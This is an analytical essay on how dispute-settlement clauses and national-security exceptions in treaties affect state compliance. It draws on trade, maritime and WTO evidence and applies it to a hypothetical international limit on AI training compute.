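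It is hard to say how much compliance depends on the dispute-settlement clause, because officials also follow treaty rules that no tribunal can enforce. The clause probably matters most when a government is divided. A foreign ministry that wants to comply can warn a defence ministry that another state would sue and win. But Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on a political-science blog, argues that outside help changes the result only when the supporters of compliance are strong enough to win with it but not strong enough to win without it. A small arms-control office facing a military that regards AI as essential to national survival would probably lose even with that help.

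National courts can do more, where they have the power. Alter gives the example of the European Union, where private litigants help to find breaches of European law and national courts penalise governments that ignore it. B's parliament could likewise write the compute limit into domestic law and let a regulator or a rival company sue. B's developers would then face a credible complaint even if A never made one. Few other treaties come close to this, and a state that wants room to cheat is unlikely to create such rights.

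### Why states leave strong clauses out

If a clause can do all this, it is surprising that governments leave it out of so many agreements. Guzman sampled 100 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 80 had no mandatory dispute-settlement clause. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found compulsory procedures far more common, mainly because, unlike Guzman, they included conciliation and left out treaties between two states.

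In an ordinary contract dispute, the party that breaks the contract pays damages to the other party. Guzman argues that when a state loses its reputation, the other side does not gain what that state loses. His later paper uses the example of a nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia. If Russia cheats and is found out, it suffers, but the United States receives almost none of what Russia has lost. Two states deciding whether to include a dispute-settlement clause therefore have to weigh the breaches it would prevent against the damage it would do when a breach happens anyway.

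In an invented example of this trade-off, preventing a breach is worth 40 to A and B together, and every breach that still happens leads to a ruling that leaves the guilty state 100 worse off. Without the clause, A and B expect to keep the agreement on 70 occasions out of 100.

| Compliance with the clause | Breaches prevented | Joint gain | Breaches that remain | Joint loss | Is the clause worthwhile? |
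|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 10 | 400 | 20 | 2,000 | No |
| 95 out of 100 | 25 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | Yes |

The clause is worth including only if it raises compliance substantially, to about 92 occasions out of 100 in this example. Guzman expects it to have the least effect when the stakes are highest, because a government that thinks a breach is vital will accept the damage to its reputation. He also expects fewer agreements to include such a clause when one state is more likely than the other to breach, because that state would usually bear the penalty and both must consent to the clause.

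Both conditions are a problem for a compute agreement. Governments may come to regard the most capable models as decisive for their security, and only a few states could exceed a high compute limit. Those states would have the most to lose from a tribunal and the most influence over whether the treaty includes one.

States are more likely to accept a dispute-settlement clause when they already expect few breaches, so some clauses in existing treaties may have gone unused because there was never much to complain about. Guzman's argument is still compatible with a clause having an effect once it exists.

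Guzman's theory also suggests ways to make a clause more acceptable. If the guilty state had to compensate the other, the penalty would no longer be a loss to the two states combined. Of the 20 treaties in his sample with a mandatory clause, 12 were bilateral investment treaties, under which a state that seizes a foreign company's assets has to pay for them. He concedes that governments otherwise rarely pay each other damages. Having more parties to the treaty could also help, because the others benefit from learning which state they cannot trust.

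### Compliance with shallow commitments

High compliance and a lack of complaints may also mean that the treaty required very little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut by 75%, possibly because it has switched to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that states usually comply because most treaties are shallow. When a treaty is shallow, G in the deterrence calculation is close to zero or negative, and B complies regardless of the other values.

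In a model of a tariff agreement between two states, deeper tariff cuts need stronger threats of punishment to sustain them. Both states start with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes a breach by abandoning the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that a strict compute limit for AI would also need a much stronger threat behind it than a loose one.

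The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues accept that some later arms agreements required deeper cuts without much formal enforcement. They hesitate to count these as counterexamples because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

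A compute limit could start out shallow and become deep without anyone changing the text. If training compute kept doubling every six months, a limit set at eight times the largest existing training run would constrain nobody for about 18 months, and would then begin to bind. If no disputes arose in those 18 months, the parties could not infer anything from that about what would happen afterwards. A limit can also be too loose to serve its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention complied fully with quotas so high that the whale population crashed.

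Chayes and Chayes explain good compliance differently. In their view, states tend to keep their agreements, and many breaches are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the capacity to carry it out. B might exceed the compute limit because the text does not say whether to count several linked runs as one, or because its regulator has no engineers who can check a developer's figures. Threatening B with a penalty would do little to fix either problem, whereas consultation and technical help might solve both. On this view, an unused tribunal is unremarkable as long as the parties are talking to each other.

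Downs and colleagues reply that some breaches are plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars, and they cite the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20% larger than Japan had announced. A vague definition can hardly explain that difference. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to some that it knew about or suspected. A tribunal alone would therefore probably not have saved the treaty.

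The two sides disagree less than they appear to, as Alter shows with the rules on oil pollution from tankers. Early rules required crews to follow a procedure at sea meant to keep oil out of the water. Crews had no incentive to follow it, and governments could hardly check whether they did. Later rules required tankers to carry particular equipment, which inspectors could see in port. Important ports turned away ships without it and insurers would not cover them, so owners reluctantly complied. Clearer rules and the threat of a penalty worked together, and Alter thinks an international court would not have helped much. The comparison with AI is imperfect because training runs don't have to pass through a checkpoint like a port.

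### When a penalty becomes a price

The deterrence calculation adds a formal penalty to the damage a breach does to B's reputation. Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that the penalty can also replace some of that damage. If a treaty sets a modest penalty, other governments may start to see a breach as acceptable as long as the guilty state pays. Paying can even make the state look cooperative, since nobody could have forced it to pay. She distinguishes a fine, which puts a price on the conduct, from a sanction, which condemns it.

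Suppose B would lose 200 in reputation from an exposed breach if the agreement had no formal penalty. If the agreement imposed a fine of 80, other governments might judge B less harshly once it had paid, so that it lost only 50 in reputation. Its total loss would then be 130, so adding the penalty would have reduced B's loss from an exposed breach.

This seems to contradict Guzman, who expects an official finding to increase the damage to B's reputation. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends largely on the size of the penalty. Brewster accepts that a penalty can strengthen an obligation if it takes away everything the state gained by breaching, or adds a punishment on top. She expects a penalty to weaken it if the penalty only compensates for the harm or applies only to the future.

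WTO remedies are relatively weak. According to Guzman's later paper, trade sanctions may only match the ongoing cost of a breach, must stop when the breach stops, and do not compensate for past harm. If a compute agreement copied these rules, a state would face almost no penalty for a four-month training run that ended before the ruling. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the penalty on the finished model's value, but they would have to agree on how to measure it.

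States that think a penalty makes up for a breach should sometimes breach the agreement and accept the penalty. An unused clause is therefore less likely to be seen this way than one that is used often. The danger is that the text alone could persuade State B's leaders that a breach would be forgivable, even if no state has ever faced the penalty.

### Stronger courts and fewer settlements

Giving a tribunal wider jurisdiction and stronger enforcement, the obvious way to make deterrence work, can backfire in three ways, according to a mathematical model of pre-trial bargaining in *Strengthening International Courts and the Early Settlement of Disputes* (Gilligan, Johns and Rosendorff, 2010). In the model, states reveal less about the strength of their legal claims, settle fewer disputes before trial, and take greater risks over valuable assets, which can lead to conflict if the court then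 refuses to intervene.

The difficulty is that neither side fully knows the other's case. A may have a clear record of the power that B's data centre used, or only a rumour. Either way, A has a reason to sound confident, and B cannot easily tell which it has. B may therefore reject an offer it would have accepted if it had seen the evidence.

The model concerns disputes that have already begun, so a court that produces fewer settlements might still prevent more breaches. Better information would also reduce the problem, and a compute agreement could require both sides to exchange measurements before A may ask for a ruling. Guzman favours anything that makes negotiation easier at this stage, such as the WTO's compulsory consultations.

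If Gilligan and colleagues are right, fewer detected breaches are settled quietly under a strong court than under a weak one, so more of them should become cases. An empty record under a strong court would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence that no breaches were detected.

### Telling deterrence from a dead letter

Guzman's later paper divides the situations a state may face into three groups, and the clause makes a difference in only one. Suppose that B's expected loss from a breach is 144 under the stronger procedure from the start of this section, and zero without the clause. If B would gain nothing from a larger training run, it complies whether or not the clause exists. If it would gain 100, it complies because of the clause. If it would gain 200, it breaches either way.

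To show that the clause constrained B, an observer therefore needs evidence that B was tempted and that the prospect of a complaint changed its decision. A general compliance rate does not provide that evidence. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could calculate one properly, and ask how Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Specific observations are more useful, although each has another possible explanation.

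| What to look at | If the clause deters | If it is a dead letter | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for large training runs | Officials shrink a run after lawyers warn of a complaint | Nobody mentions the procedure | Officials feared export controls or bad publicity |
| Breaches that other parties know about | A threatens to file and B backs down | A knows and does nothing | B had made a mistake and would have corrected it anyway |
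| Preparation for a case | Governments collect evidence and appoint arbitrators | The list of arbitrators stays empty | Appointments are routine |
| Size of training runs | Runs stay just below the limit in states bound by the procedure, but exceed it in states that opted out | Both groups behave alike | States that opted out already planned to exceed the limit |
| Loss of the tribunal | Breaches increase when it stops working | Nothing changes | Governments changed their policies for other reasons |

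Internal documents are the best evidence because they can show both the temptation to break an agreement and the reason for resisting it. They are also the hardest evidence to get, since governments usually keep legal advice on security matters secret for decades, and a company may drop a project before any official writes about it. Researchers can compare the behaviour of states with and without a clause much sooner, and statistical studies do this for many treaties at once. These comparisons have to account for the problem in Guzman's theory that states choose which clauses to accept.

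Comparing states' behaviour before and after they lose access to a working tribunal avoids part of that problem, because the states and their promises stay the same while the threat of a ruling weakens. The vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body come close to allowing this comparison, and deterrence theory predicts that breaches have increased since they arose. But trade policy has changed so much for other reasons, including the Trump administration's tariffs, that it would be hard to attribute an increase to the vacancies alone. A compute agreement would be easier to study this way if the parties had recorded the size of their training runs from the beginning.

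## What studies of other treaties find about unused procedures

Governments' internal documents are hard to get, so researchers mostly count how many treaties contain a clause and how often states invoke it, and compare how states behave depending on whether they accepted a strong procedure. Most of their evidence comes from trade and maritime claims, where states have a record going back decades.

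### How common the clauses are

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reported in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007) that only about half had any provision for resolving disputes. In her later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she adds that these provisions range from friendly negotiation to mandatory adjudication. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements had one, and about twice that share of the human rights agreements did. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang's figure of three-quarters is higher, probably because they looked only at multilateral treaties, while Koremenos also included bilateral ones.

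To explain the pattern, Koremenos and trained students judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve. Other coders recorded its design, so that one judgement would not influence the other (Koremenos 2009, a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*). Dispute-settlement clauses were more common when the parties faced uncertainty, when each could gain by cheating although all would benefit from cooperation, and when a government might later want to abandon a promise that suited it at the time. France and Mauritius faced all three problems in their 1973 investment treaty. Nobody knew how the Mauritian economy would develop, either state could gain by seizing the other's investments, and Mauritius wanted to bind its future governments so that foreigners would invest.

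Koremenos concludes that states tend not to create a procedure they are unlikely to need. This is hard to reconcile with Guzman's argument that states accept mandatory procedures mainly when they expect few breaches. The conflict may arise partly because the two counted different things. Koremenos counts a promise to negotiate as a provision, and a government gives up very little by making one.

If she is right, an unused clause is more puzzling, because the negotiators included it expecting trouble. The trouble may never have come, the parties may have dealt with it in some other way, or the clause may have discouraged it. Her data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, since they cover what a text says and not what states did afterwards. Claussen's *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* also mentions that some clauses are copied from one trade agreement to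 the next. A copied clause may go unused because nobody had a particular dispute in mind for it.

### Trade panels that few states use

States have rarely made formal use of the dispute procedures in regional and bilateral trade agreements. Of the 727 agreements in the dataset that Claussen uses, 80% provide for consultations, 46% for arbitration, 23% for mediation and 5% for a standing court. Asian trade agreements have some of the more detailed procedures, yet Claussen knows of no dispute between their members that ended in a ruling.

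Claussen cites evidence that more ambitious trade agreements have stronger dispute-settlement procedures on average, which counts against the idea that states accept arbitration only when they have promised little. But by one count, more than half of the agreements with arbitration exclude at least one subject from it, most often competition policy. An ambitious agreement with a strong procedure may still exclude an ambitious commitment from that procedure, as DEPA does with the location of computing facilities.

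In the draft paper *Friendship and Trade Agreements*, Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal (2025) counted the formal disputes between states under trade agreements and found only 15 under all bilateral agreements combined. Disputes were more common under agreements among several states, and just over half of all these disputes arose under the North American Free Trade Agreement or the bilateral agreements that preceded it.

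Stiller and colleagues do not think the other states were all complying. They argue that small breaches are almost inevitable in a complex trade relationship, and that officials avoid formal complaints to protect that relationship. The same people may meet before and after a complaint becomes formal, but filing formally signals an escalation and tends to bring in politicians. A Chilean negotiator told them, "we don't even call them disputes, we call them disagreements".

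Chile had already seen how a formal dispute could escalate. Colombia complained to the WTO in 2001 about how Chile classified sugar, and in 2004 it asked for arbitration under an agreement between the two countries. The panel ruled for Colombia, Chile did not comply, and Colombia suspended trade benefits. Chile then started a case of its own. The governments ended the dispute in 2006 with a protocol to their agreement, and in 2009 they concluded a full trade agreement. No formal dispute has arisen under that agreement, which may be because its text is better, relations are warmer, or both governments want to avoid repeating the experience.

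### What became of 496 consultations

Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, is unusual in publishing what happens to disagreements before they reach a tribunal. Members first raise a problem in a commission of technical officials, and can then take it to ministers and finally ask for arbitration. Stiller and colleagues used the commission's records to trace 496 consultations between 1996 and 2023.

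| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as concluded | 47% | 233 |
| Concluded, but explicitly without a satisfactory result | 17% | 84 |
| Still pending, mostly for more than 20 years | 25% | 124 |
| Presented, with no direct response or further action | 11% | 55 |

Arbitrators have issued 12 awards in Mercosur's history, the last in 2006. A standing tribunal that reviews such awards has ruled in four disputes, most recently in 2012. The consultation records also show dozens of complaints that openly failed and went no further. Someone who looked only at the rulings would miss these complaints and might conclude that members had stopped breaking the rules, or had stopped minding when others broke them.

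That is good evidence against treating a lack of rulings as a sign of compliance, but weaker evidence about whether the possibility of arbitration had an effect. Some of the 233 concluded consultations may have succeeded because the accused state wanted to avoid arbitration, but the records do not include reasons. The pending complaints did not necessarily all fail, since governments may have settled some privately and others may have stopped mattering.

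The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Most consultations took place in Mercosur's early years, and there have been few since 2008. The decline came around the time the bloc set up its standing tribunal, which is consistent with a stronger procedure preventing breaches. It is equally consistent with member states losing interest in the bloc's procedures, because they largely stopped using arbitration too.

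Such talks can take years. In June 2014 Brazil asked Argentina to confirm that it had suspended imports of Brazilian beef and cattle, and to provide the science behind the decision. Argentina replied the next day that it was reviewing its classification of the risk of mad cow disease. After long silences and more technical notes from Brazil, Argentina announced in May 2017 that the review was complete and that it would open its market once the necessary certificates had been issued. The commission closed the case five months later. Waiting this long may be sensible between neighbours who trade for decades, but in the compute example, B could have finished several four-month training runs while A waited for an answer.

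### Who complains, and why

If states avoid complaining to protect their relations with each other, complaints should be more common when someone else can bring them. The European Union is an extreme example. By the summer of 2024 the European Commission, which polices compliance with EU law, had issued just over 24,000 decisions in proceedings over suspected breaches and had taken about 2,500 cases to the EU's court, according to Stiller and colleagues. That court had heard only nine cases between member states. Members clearly break EU law more often than that, but the low number may exaggerate their reluctance to sue each other, because a government has little reason to sue a neighbour when the Commission will do it.

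In the Andean Community, another South American bloc, Stiller and colleagues could compare the years before and after a change in the rules. Until the late 1990s, only member states and the bloc's secretariat could start proceedings over a breach, and just eight such cases reached the tribunal. A reform then let companies and individuals complain to the secretariat, and the number of cases grew considerably. Since 1998, the secretariat has initiated 77% of the proceedings that ended in one of its decisions, private parties 16% and states 7%. This suggests that there were few cases before the reform partly because companies and individuals couldn't complain. However, the bloc was also reviving its economic integration in the 1990s, which probably gave its members more obligations that they could breach.

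Even when states do complain, they do not simply pick the worst breaches. Davis (2015), in *The Political Logic of Dispute Settlement*, introduces several studies of the motives behind WTO cases:

- Chad Bown and Kara Reynolds found that the cases covered an average of $55 billion in lost trade a year, although 14% concerned trade worth less than $1 million a year. Complainants had typically lost more trade than the exporters that stayed out.
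- A study by Pervez found that governments were more likely to challenge barriers to their exports in the years before an election.
- Brutger and Morse found that panels were more likely to avoid ruling on some of a complainant's claims when the United States or the European Union was losing. They think panellists want to be appointed again and therefore avoid offending the most powerful members.

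These findings make the chances in the deterrence calculation harder to estimate, because the chance of a complaint depends on the complaining state's politics and the chance of an adverse finding may depend on who is accused. The chance of a penalty looks modest. Stiller and colleagues cite research showing that WTO members imposed trade sanctions in only about a quarter of the cases where they had permission, and usually well below the permitted level. The losing states in the other cases did not all necessarily escape consequences, since some may have complied or settled.

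Many WTO cases simply stopped. About 120 disputes ended with a settlement or a withdrawal, according to Stiller and colleagues, and another 99 had sat at the consultation stage for more than 20 years. Counting all 99 dormant cases as settled would nearly double the number of settlements.

### Choosing a tribunal before a dispute

Trade records mostly show what happens after a complaint. To find an anticipatory effect, researchers need to compare states that face different procedures before any dispute begins. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994, allows a comparison close to this. Each party can declare which tribunal it accepts for disputes under the convention, such as the ICJ or a specialised tribunal for the law of the sea. A party that makes no declaration faces arbitration by default. Some subjects fall outside these procedures, and states can opt out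 of others, including disputes over maritime boundaries.

Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Andrew Owsiak used these differences in their 2021 article *Judicialization of the Sea*. Their data contain 143 maritime claims between pairs of states in Europe and the Western Hemisphere from 1900 to 2001. They compared pairs of states year by year, including pairs with no dispute, which let them examine whether disputes arose at all. States that had filed a declaration had fewer maritime claims, held more peaceful negotiations and had less need for a court to settle their disputes.

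Mitchell and Owsiak offer two reasons why a declaration might have this effect. It makes the threat of going to court more believable, and it tells the other side which judges would hear the case, so both sides can study those judges' earlier rulings. On this account, a state can benefit from a tribunal it never uses. In a wider dataset of 270 maritime claims from 1900 to 2010, states turned to arbitration or a court in only 29.

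Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the most direct support for an anticipatory effect. There are several problems with using it as evidence that an unused clause constrains states:

- The comparison is between states that chose a tribunal and states that left the default in place. Since both groups belong to a convention with compulsory procedures, the study cannot show what would happen with no procedure at all.
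- The data end seven years after the convention came into force, which is a short time in which to observe its effects.
- States were free to choose whether to file a declaration, and those with few quarrels may have been the most willing.

*International Judicial Performance and the Law of the Sea*, a reply to the article by other scholars, questions whether courts clarify the law enough for governments to predict their rulings. If courts do not, the declarations might still make a lawsuit more likely, but they would be less useful for predicting its outcome.

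The convention also created some of the disputes its tribunals might settle. Alter points out in her *Introduction to the Symposium on Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Andrew P. Owsiak* that the convention gave coastal states rights over fish and seabed resources in zones that often overlap, which produced about 400 new boundary questions. The negotiators intended governments, not courts, to resolve them. A small number of boundary cases therefore partly reflects that intention, and does not by itself show that the courts deterred anyone.

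Some governments have tried to keep courts out. Davis describes a study by Áslaug Ásgeirsdóttir and Martin Steinwand of 186 agreements on maritime boundaries. Most did not mention dispute settlement, which left the legal procedures of the law of the sea convention in place, but 56 said that the parties would settle disagreements by negotiating. Poor states were the most likely to choose negotiation, which was also more common between states of very unequal wealth. Many small states do not want a judge even when facing a stronger neighbour, and the cost of litigation seems to be one reason. That cost would probably also discourage them from using an AI tribunal, where a case could require experts in chips and data centres.

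### States that would have complied anyway

The maritime study illustrates the selection problem, which affects any comparison between states with and without a clause. States choose whether to accept a clause, and those that do may have intended to comply before it could have any effect.

A made-up example shows how large the resulting error can be. In it, 100 states decide whether to accept a tribunal for a compute limit, and the tribunal has no effect on any of them. Sixty cautious states keep to the limit 95% of the time, and 40 ambitious ones keep to it 60% of the time. Fifty of the cautious states accept the tribunal, but only ten of the ambitious ones do. Compliance is then about 89% among the states that accepted and 69% among those that refused. Comparing only these two rates would make the tribunal appear to raise compliance by about 20 percentage points.

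The selection problem can also arise earlier, when states decide whether to sign an agreement. In *Dispute resolution provisions* (2016), Koremenos recalls Downs and colleagues' argument that states join only agreements that already suit their interests, and asks why governments would then bother to put dispute-settlement clauses in half of them. She finds that these clauses are more common where cooperation is difficult, which suggests that negotiators expect them to have some effect, though negotiators can be wrong.

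Koremenos's finding also means that selection can hide a real effect. If states add clauses mainly to agreements that they are tempted to break, those agreements may be breached more often than others even when the clauses prevent many breaches. A researcher comparing the two groups would then underestimate the clauses' effect. Selection among states probably creates the opposite bias, making clauses look more effective than they are. It is hard to say which way a given study errs without knowing the size of each bias.

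Statistical controls can account only for differences between states that researchers can measure, such as wealth, trade or whether a country is a democracy. A government's private intention to cheat is much harder to observe. Comparing the same state before and after it accepts a tribunal removes differences that stay constant over time. But if a new government accepts the tribunal and changes the underlying policy in the same year, researchers still cannot tell whether the tribunal caused the change.

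### When WTO appeals stopped

Selection bias is less of a problem when studying the loss of the WTO's Appellate Body, because most governments did not choose to lose it. The body needs three members to hear a case, and the United States blocked new appointments until only one member remained in December 2019.

Besides the later upheaval in trade policy, several things complicate a comparison of breaches before and after that date:

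- Governments saw the shutdown coming. The United States had been blocking appointments for more than two years, so some may have changed their behaviour before the date on which a study would start counting.
- The pandemic began within months, and many countries restricted exports of medical goods for reasons that had nothing to do with the WTO.
- The procedure weakened but did not disappear. A panel report can still embarrass a government, and a loser may decide not to appeal.

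Some members, including the European Union and China, later agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. A binding ruling remained possible between these members but not between, say, the European Union and the United States, so a researcher could check whether new trade barriers fell more heavily on countries outside the arrangement. But many barriers apply to imports from all countries, so a government that wants to avoid a case from an arbitration partner may also treat outsiders well. Members also chose whether to join the arrangement, so this comparison has the same selection problem.

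The drop in complaints by 2022 is consistent with governments thinking that cases had become less worthwhile, so governments can use a procedure less because it has become weaker. The drop does not show whether breaches increased. Complaints then recovered while the Appellate Body was still empty, which suggests that governments see some value in complaining even when the loser can block the result, perhaps because it puts their objection on record or pleases an industry at home.

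Other trade agreements have their own dispute panels, which states have seldom used. Claussen writes that disputes under these agreements have become more frequent in recent years, partly because of the WTO's decline. This suggests that states had left the panels alone partly because they had a better-known procedure available. A clause can therefore go unused for decades and still be usable when circumstances change. A clause in a compute agreement might likewise become more useful if, for example, direct talks between leaders broke down. But compute has no equivalent of the WTO, so a preference for a better-known procedure of that kind would not explain why states had left the clause unused.

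### How far the evidence reaches AI

Tariffs, maritime boundaries and training runs differ in ways that matter for almost every result above.

| | Tariff | Maritime boundary | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can another state see a breach? | Yes, importers have to pay the tariff | Often, because ships and drilling rigs are visible | Only with good verification or intelligence |
| Who pushes for a complaint? | Exporters that lose sales | Fishing and energy companies | Perhaps only security officials |
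| Can a late ruling still help? | Yes, if the government removes the tariff | Mostly, although it cannot put back fish or oil | Only if it restricts or deletes the finished model |
| How fast does the situation change? | Over months or years | Often over decades | Within months |

Little of the evidence in Koremenos's data comes from agreements like a compute limit. Her 2009 paper covers 145 agreements, of which 25 concern security. Uncertainty about what the other parties were doing was a problem in only two of the security agreements (8%). It was a problem in 52% of the human rights agreements, but a government's treatment of its own citizens seldom threatens another state's survival. Agreements that combine high security stakes with hidden conduct are probably rare partly because states find them hard to conclude.

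The finding most likely to hold for AI is that breaches can be common even when complaints are rare. This was true in Mercosur even though the members knew about the problems, met regularly and had a tribunal to go to. In an AI agreement, secrecy would add breaches that no other state knew about. Rivals might also often choose not to complain about the breaches they did discover. A Brazilian official may overlook a breach to keep a good working relationship with an Argentine colleague, whereas a US official might say nothing about a Chinese training run to protect the source who revealed it.

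The maritime result is harder to apply. A declaration can discourage a state from making a maritime claim because such claims are public by nature, and the other side can respond as soon as it hears of one. B could exceed a compute limit without announcing it, so a more credible threat to sue would matter only if A had a reasonable chance of finding out. B could also expect to finish training before the judges met. Verification and a fast timetable would strengthen the case for an anticipatory effect, but the maritime study could not show by how much.

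The trade evidence is more useful for promises to sell chips or provide access to a model. The buyer knows when a delivery fails to arrive, companies on both sides lose money and can press their governments to act, and a late ruling can still restore supply. A state that breaks such a promise is likely to cite security reasons, which raises the question of whether a tribunal may examine that claim.

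## What semiconductor trade disputes show about national-security exceptions

Article XXI is the national-security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is still the WTO's main treaty on goods. Governments drafted the article in 1947, but no panel interpreted it until 2019. The disputes over it, two of them about chips, are the closest guide to how a security exception might work in an agreement on compute.

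### What Article XXI allows

Most of the argument is about one paragraph, which lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
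- The government takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

The words "which it considers" make this clause at least partly self-judging. They might let a government decide only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the headings applies. On the widest reading, a government could win its case just by declaring an emergency.

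How the security exception is read could decide whether a compute limit deters states. Under the stronger procedure described earlier, B expected to lose 144 from a breach that would gain it 100, partly because the tribunal had a 0.8 chance of ruling against it. If B had an even chance of persuading the tribunal that a security exception covered its training run, the 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and the expected loss to 72, so B would breach the limit. If the exception were wholly self-judging, B would expect no penalty.

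### Ukraine's complaint against Russia

After the 2014 conflict began, Russia restricted goods travelling by road and rail from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine requested WTO consultations in September 2016, and the panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), came more than two and a half years later. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its security claim. The United States, a third party in the case, also thought that the panel should not review it.

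The panel disagreed with both. It accepted that the article's grammar allowed the widest reading, but reasoned that the three headings would limit nothing if each government decided for itself whether they applied.

The negotiating record supported the same conclusion. In July 1947 the US delegation compared two wordings, "relating to" and "and to relate to". It understood the second as leaving more to a state's own judgement, and proposed text that used the first. A US delegate told the other negotiators that the exception should not be broad enough to cover measures "which really have a commercial purpose". When Australia asked whether security measures would be exempt from the complaints procedure, the delegate said they would not.

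The panel's test divides the decisions between the panel and the government:

1. The panel decides whether one of the headings applies. An emergency can be an armed conflict or a latent one, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An ordinary political or economic quarrel is not enough.
2. The government largely defines its own essential security interests, but it has to do so in good faith. It cannot simply give a trade interest a new label.
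3. The panel checks whether the measure has a plausible connection to those interests. The threshold is low, since the measure only has to be "not implausible" as a way of protecting them, as Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, explains.
4. The government decides whether the measure is necessary, so the panel does not ask whether a milder one would have worked.

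Russia passed this test while explaining very little. It described its emergency as "hypothetical", involving unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and foreign sanctions. When asked how closely this matched reality, its representative cited a passage in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel thought this identified the situation clearly enough, partly because it was common knowledge. An article on the ruling, *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), calls the panel's reasoning on plausibility circular and argues that the panel should have assessed the restrictions more strictly.

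A government can still fail the test. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that had pirated a Qatari network's programmes. According to Jaffe, the panel applied an almost identical exception in the WTO's intellectual-property agreement. It accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia was concerned about terrorism and extremism, but could not see how leaving piracy unpunished helped with either. But it excused measures that made it hard for Qataris to enforce their rights in Saudi Arabia.

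### The steel and aluminium rulings

The next important test involved a much more powerful government, the United States. In December 2022 panels ruled on its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, after complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They found that the tariffs broke GATT rules and that the United States had not shown an emergency to justify them. Later that month another panel rejected the US security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". It took an emergency to mean a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states, and did not think US concerns about human rights in Hong Kong amounted to one.

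The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2022) rejected the steel and aluminium reports on the day they came out. It said the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO could not review national-security questions, and that it did not intend to remove the tariffs as a result of these disputes. The law firm Wiley explains in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Measures* that an appeal would put the cases on hold indefinitely because the Appellate Body had no members. The United States also planned to ask WTO members for an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

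Eight months later, the United States welcomed a panel report on the same subject, which treated the steel and aluminium tariffs as security measures and found China's retaliation against them illegal (USTR 2023). Washington apparently objected to panels judging its security measures, but not to a panel classifying the tariffs as security measures and ruling against the retaliation.

In the steel and aluminium disputes, WTO panels read the security exception narrowly and the complainants won, but the complainants had no way to make the result final. Other exporters got some relief by negotiating. Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, says the Biden administration used the tariffs to extract quota arrangements from trading partners.

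### China's complaint about chip controls

The case known as DS615 concerns US export controls on advanced chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of these chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, including some goods that other countries make with American technology. WTO documents, most of which Jaffe cites, show what followed:

1. On 12 December 2022 China asked for consultations. It claimed, among other things, that the United States treated exports to China less favourably than the same exports to other members, and that the controls were unlawful restrictions on exports. It argued that their real purpose was to preserve America's technological lead.
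2. The US trade spokesman, Adam Hodge, said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). In January 2023 the United States nevertheless agreed to consultations. Its written reply said that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve questions of national security.
3. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. The United States accepted Taiwan because of its large share of the chip market. It refused Russia, partly because of the invasion of Ukraine.
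4. China revised its request in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. The last addition followed a new round of US controls in December 2024.

China does not appear to have asked for a panel, although it could have done so after the 60-day consultation period. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending and records no step towards a panel. Jaffe also described it in 2026 as never having gone beyond consultations.

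China is generally willing to litigate. It took the steel and aluminium case to a ruling, and it later asked for a panel on Indian technology tariffs and solar incentives, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*. It may have held back over chips because it could lose. Jaffe thinks the United States would struggle to prove an emergency but would have a better argument that the controls concern goods supplying a military establishment. He cites a Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls.

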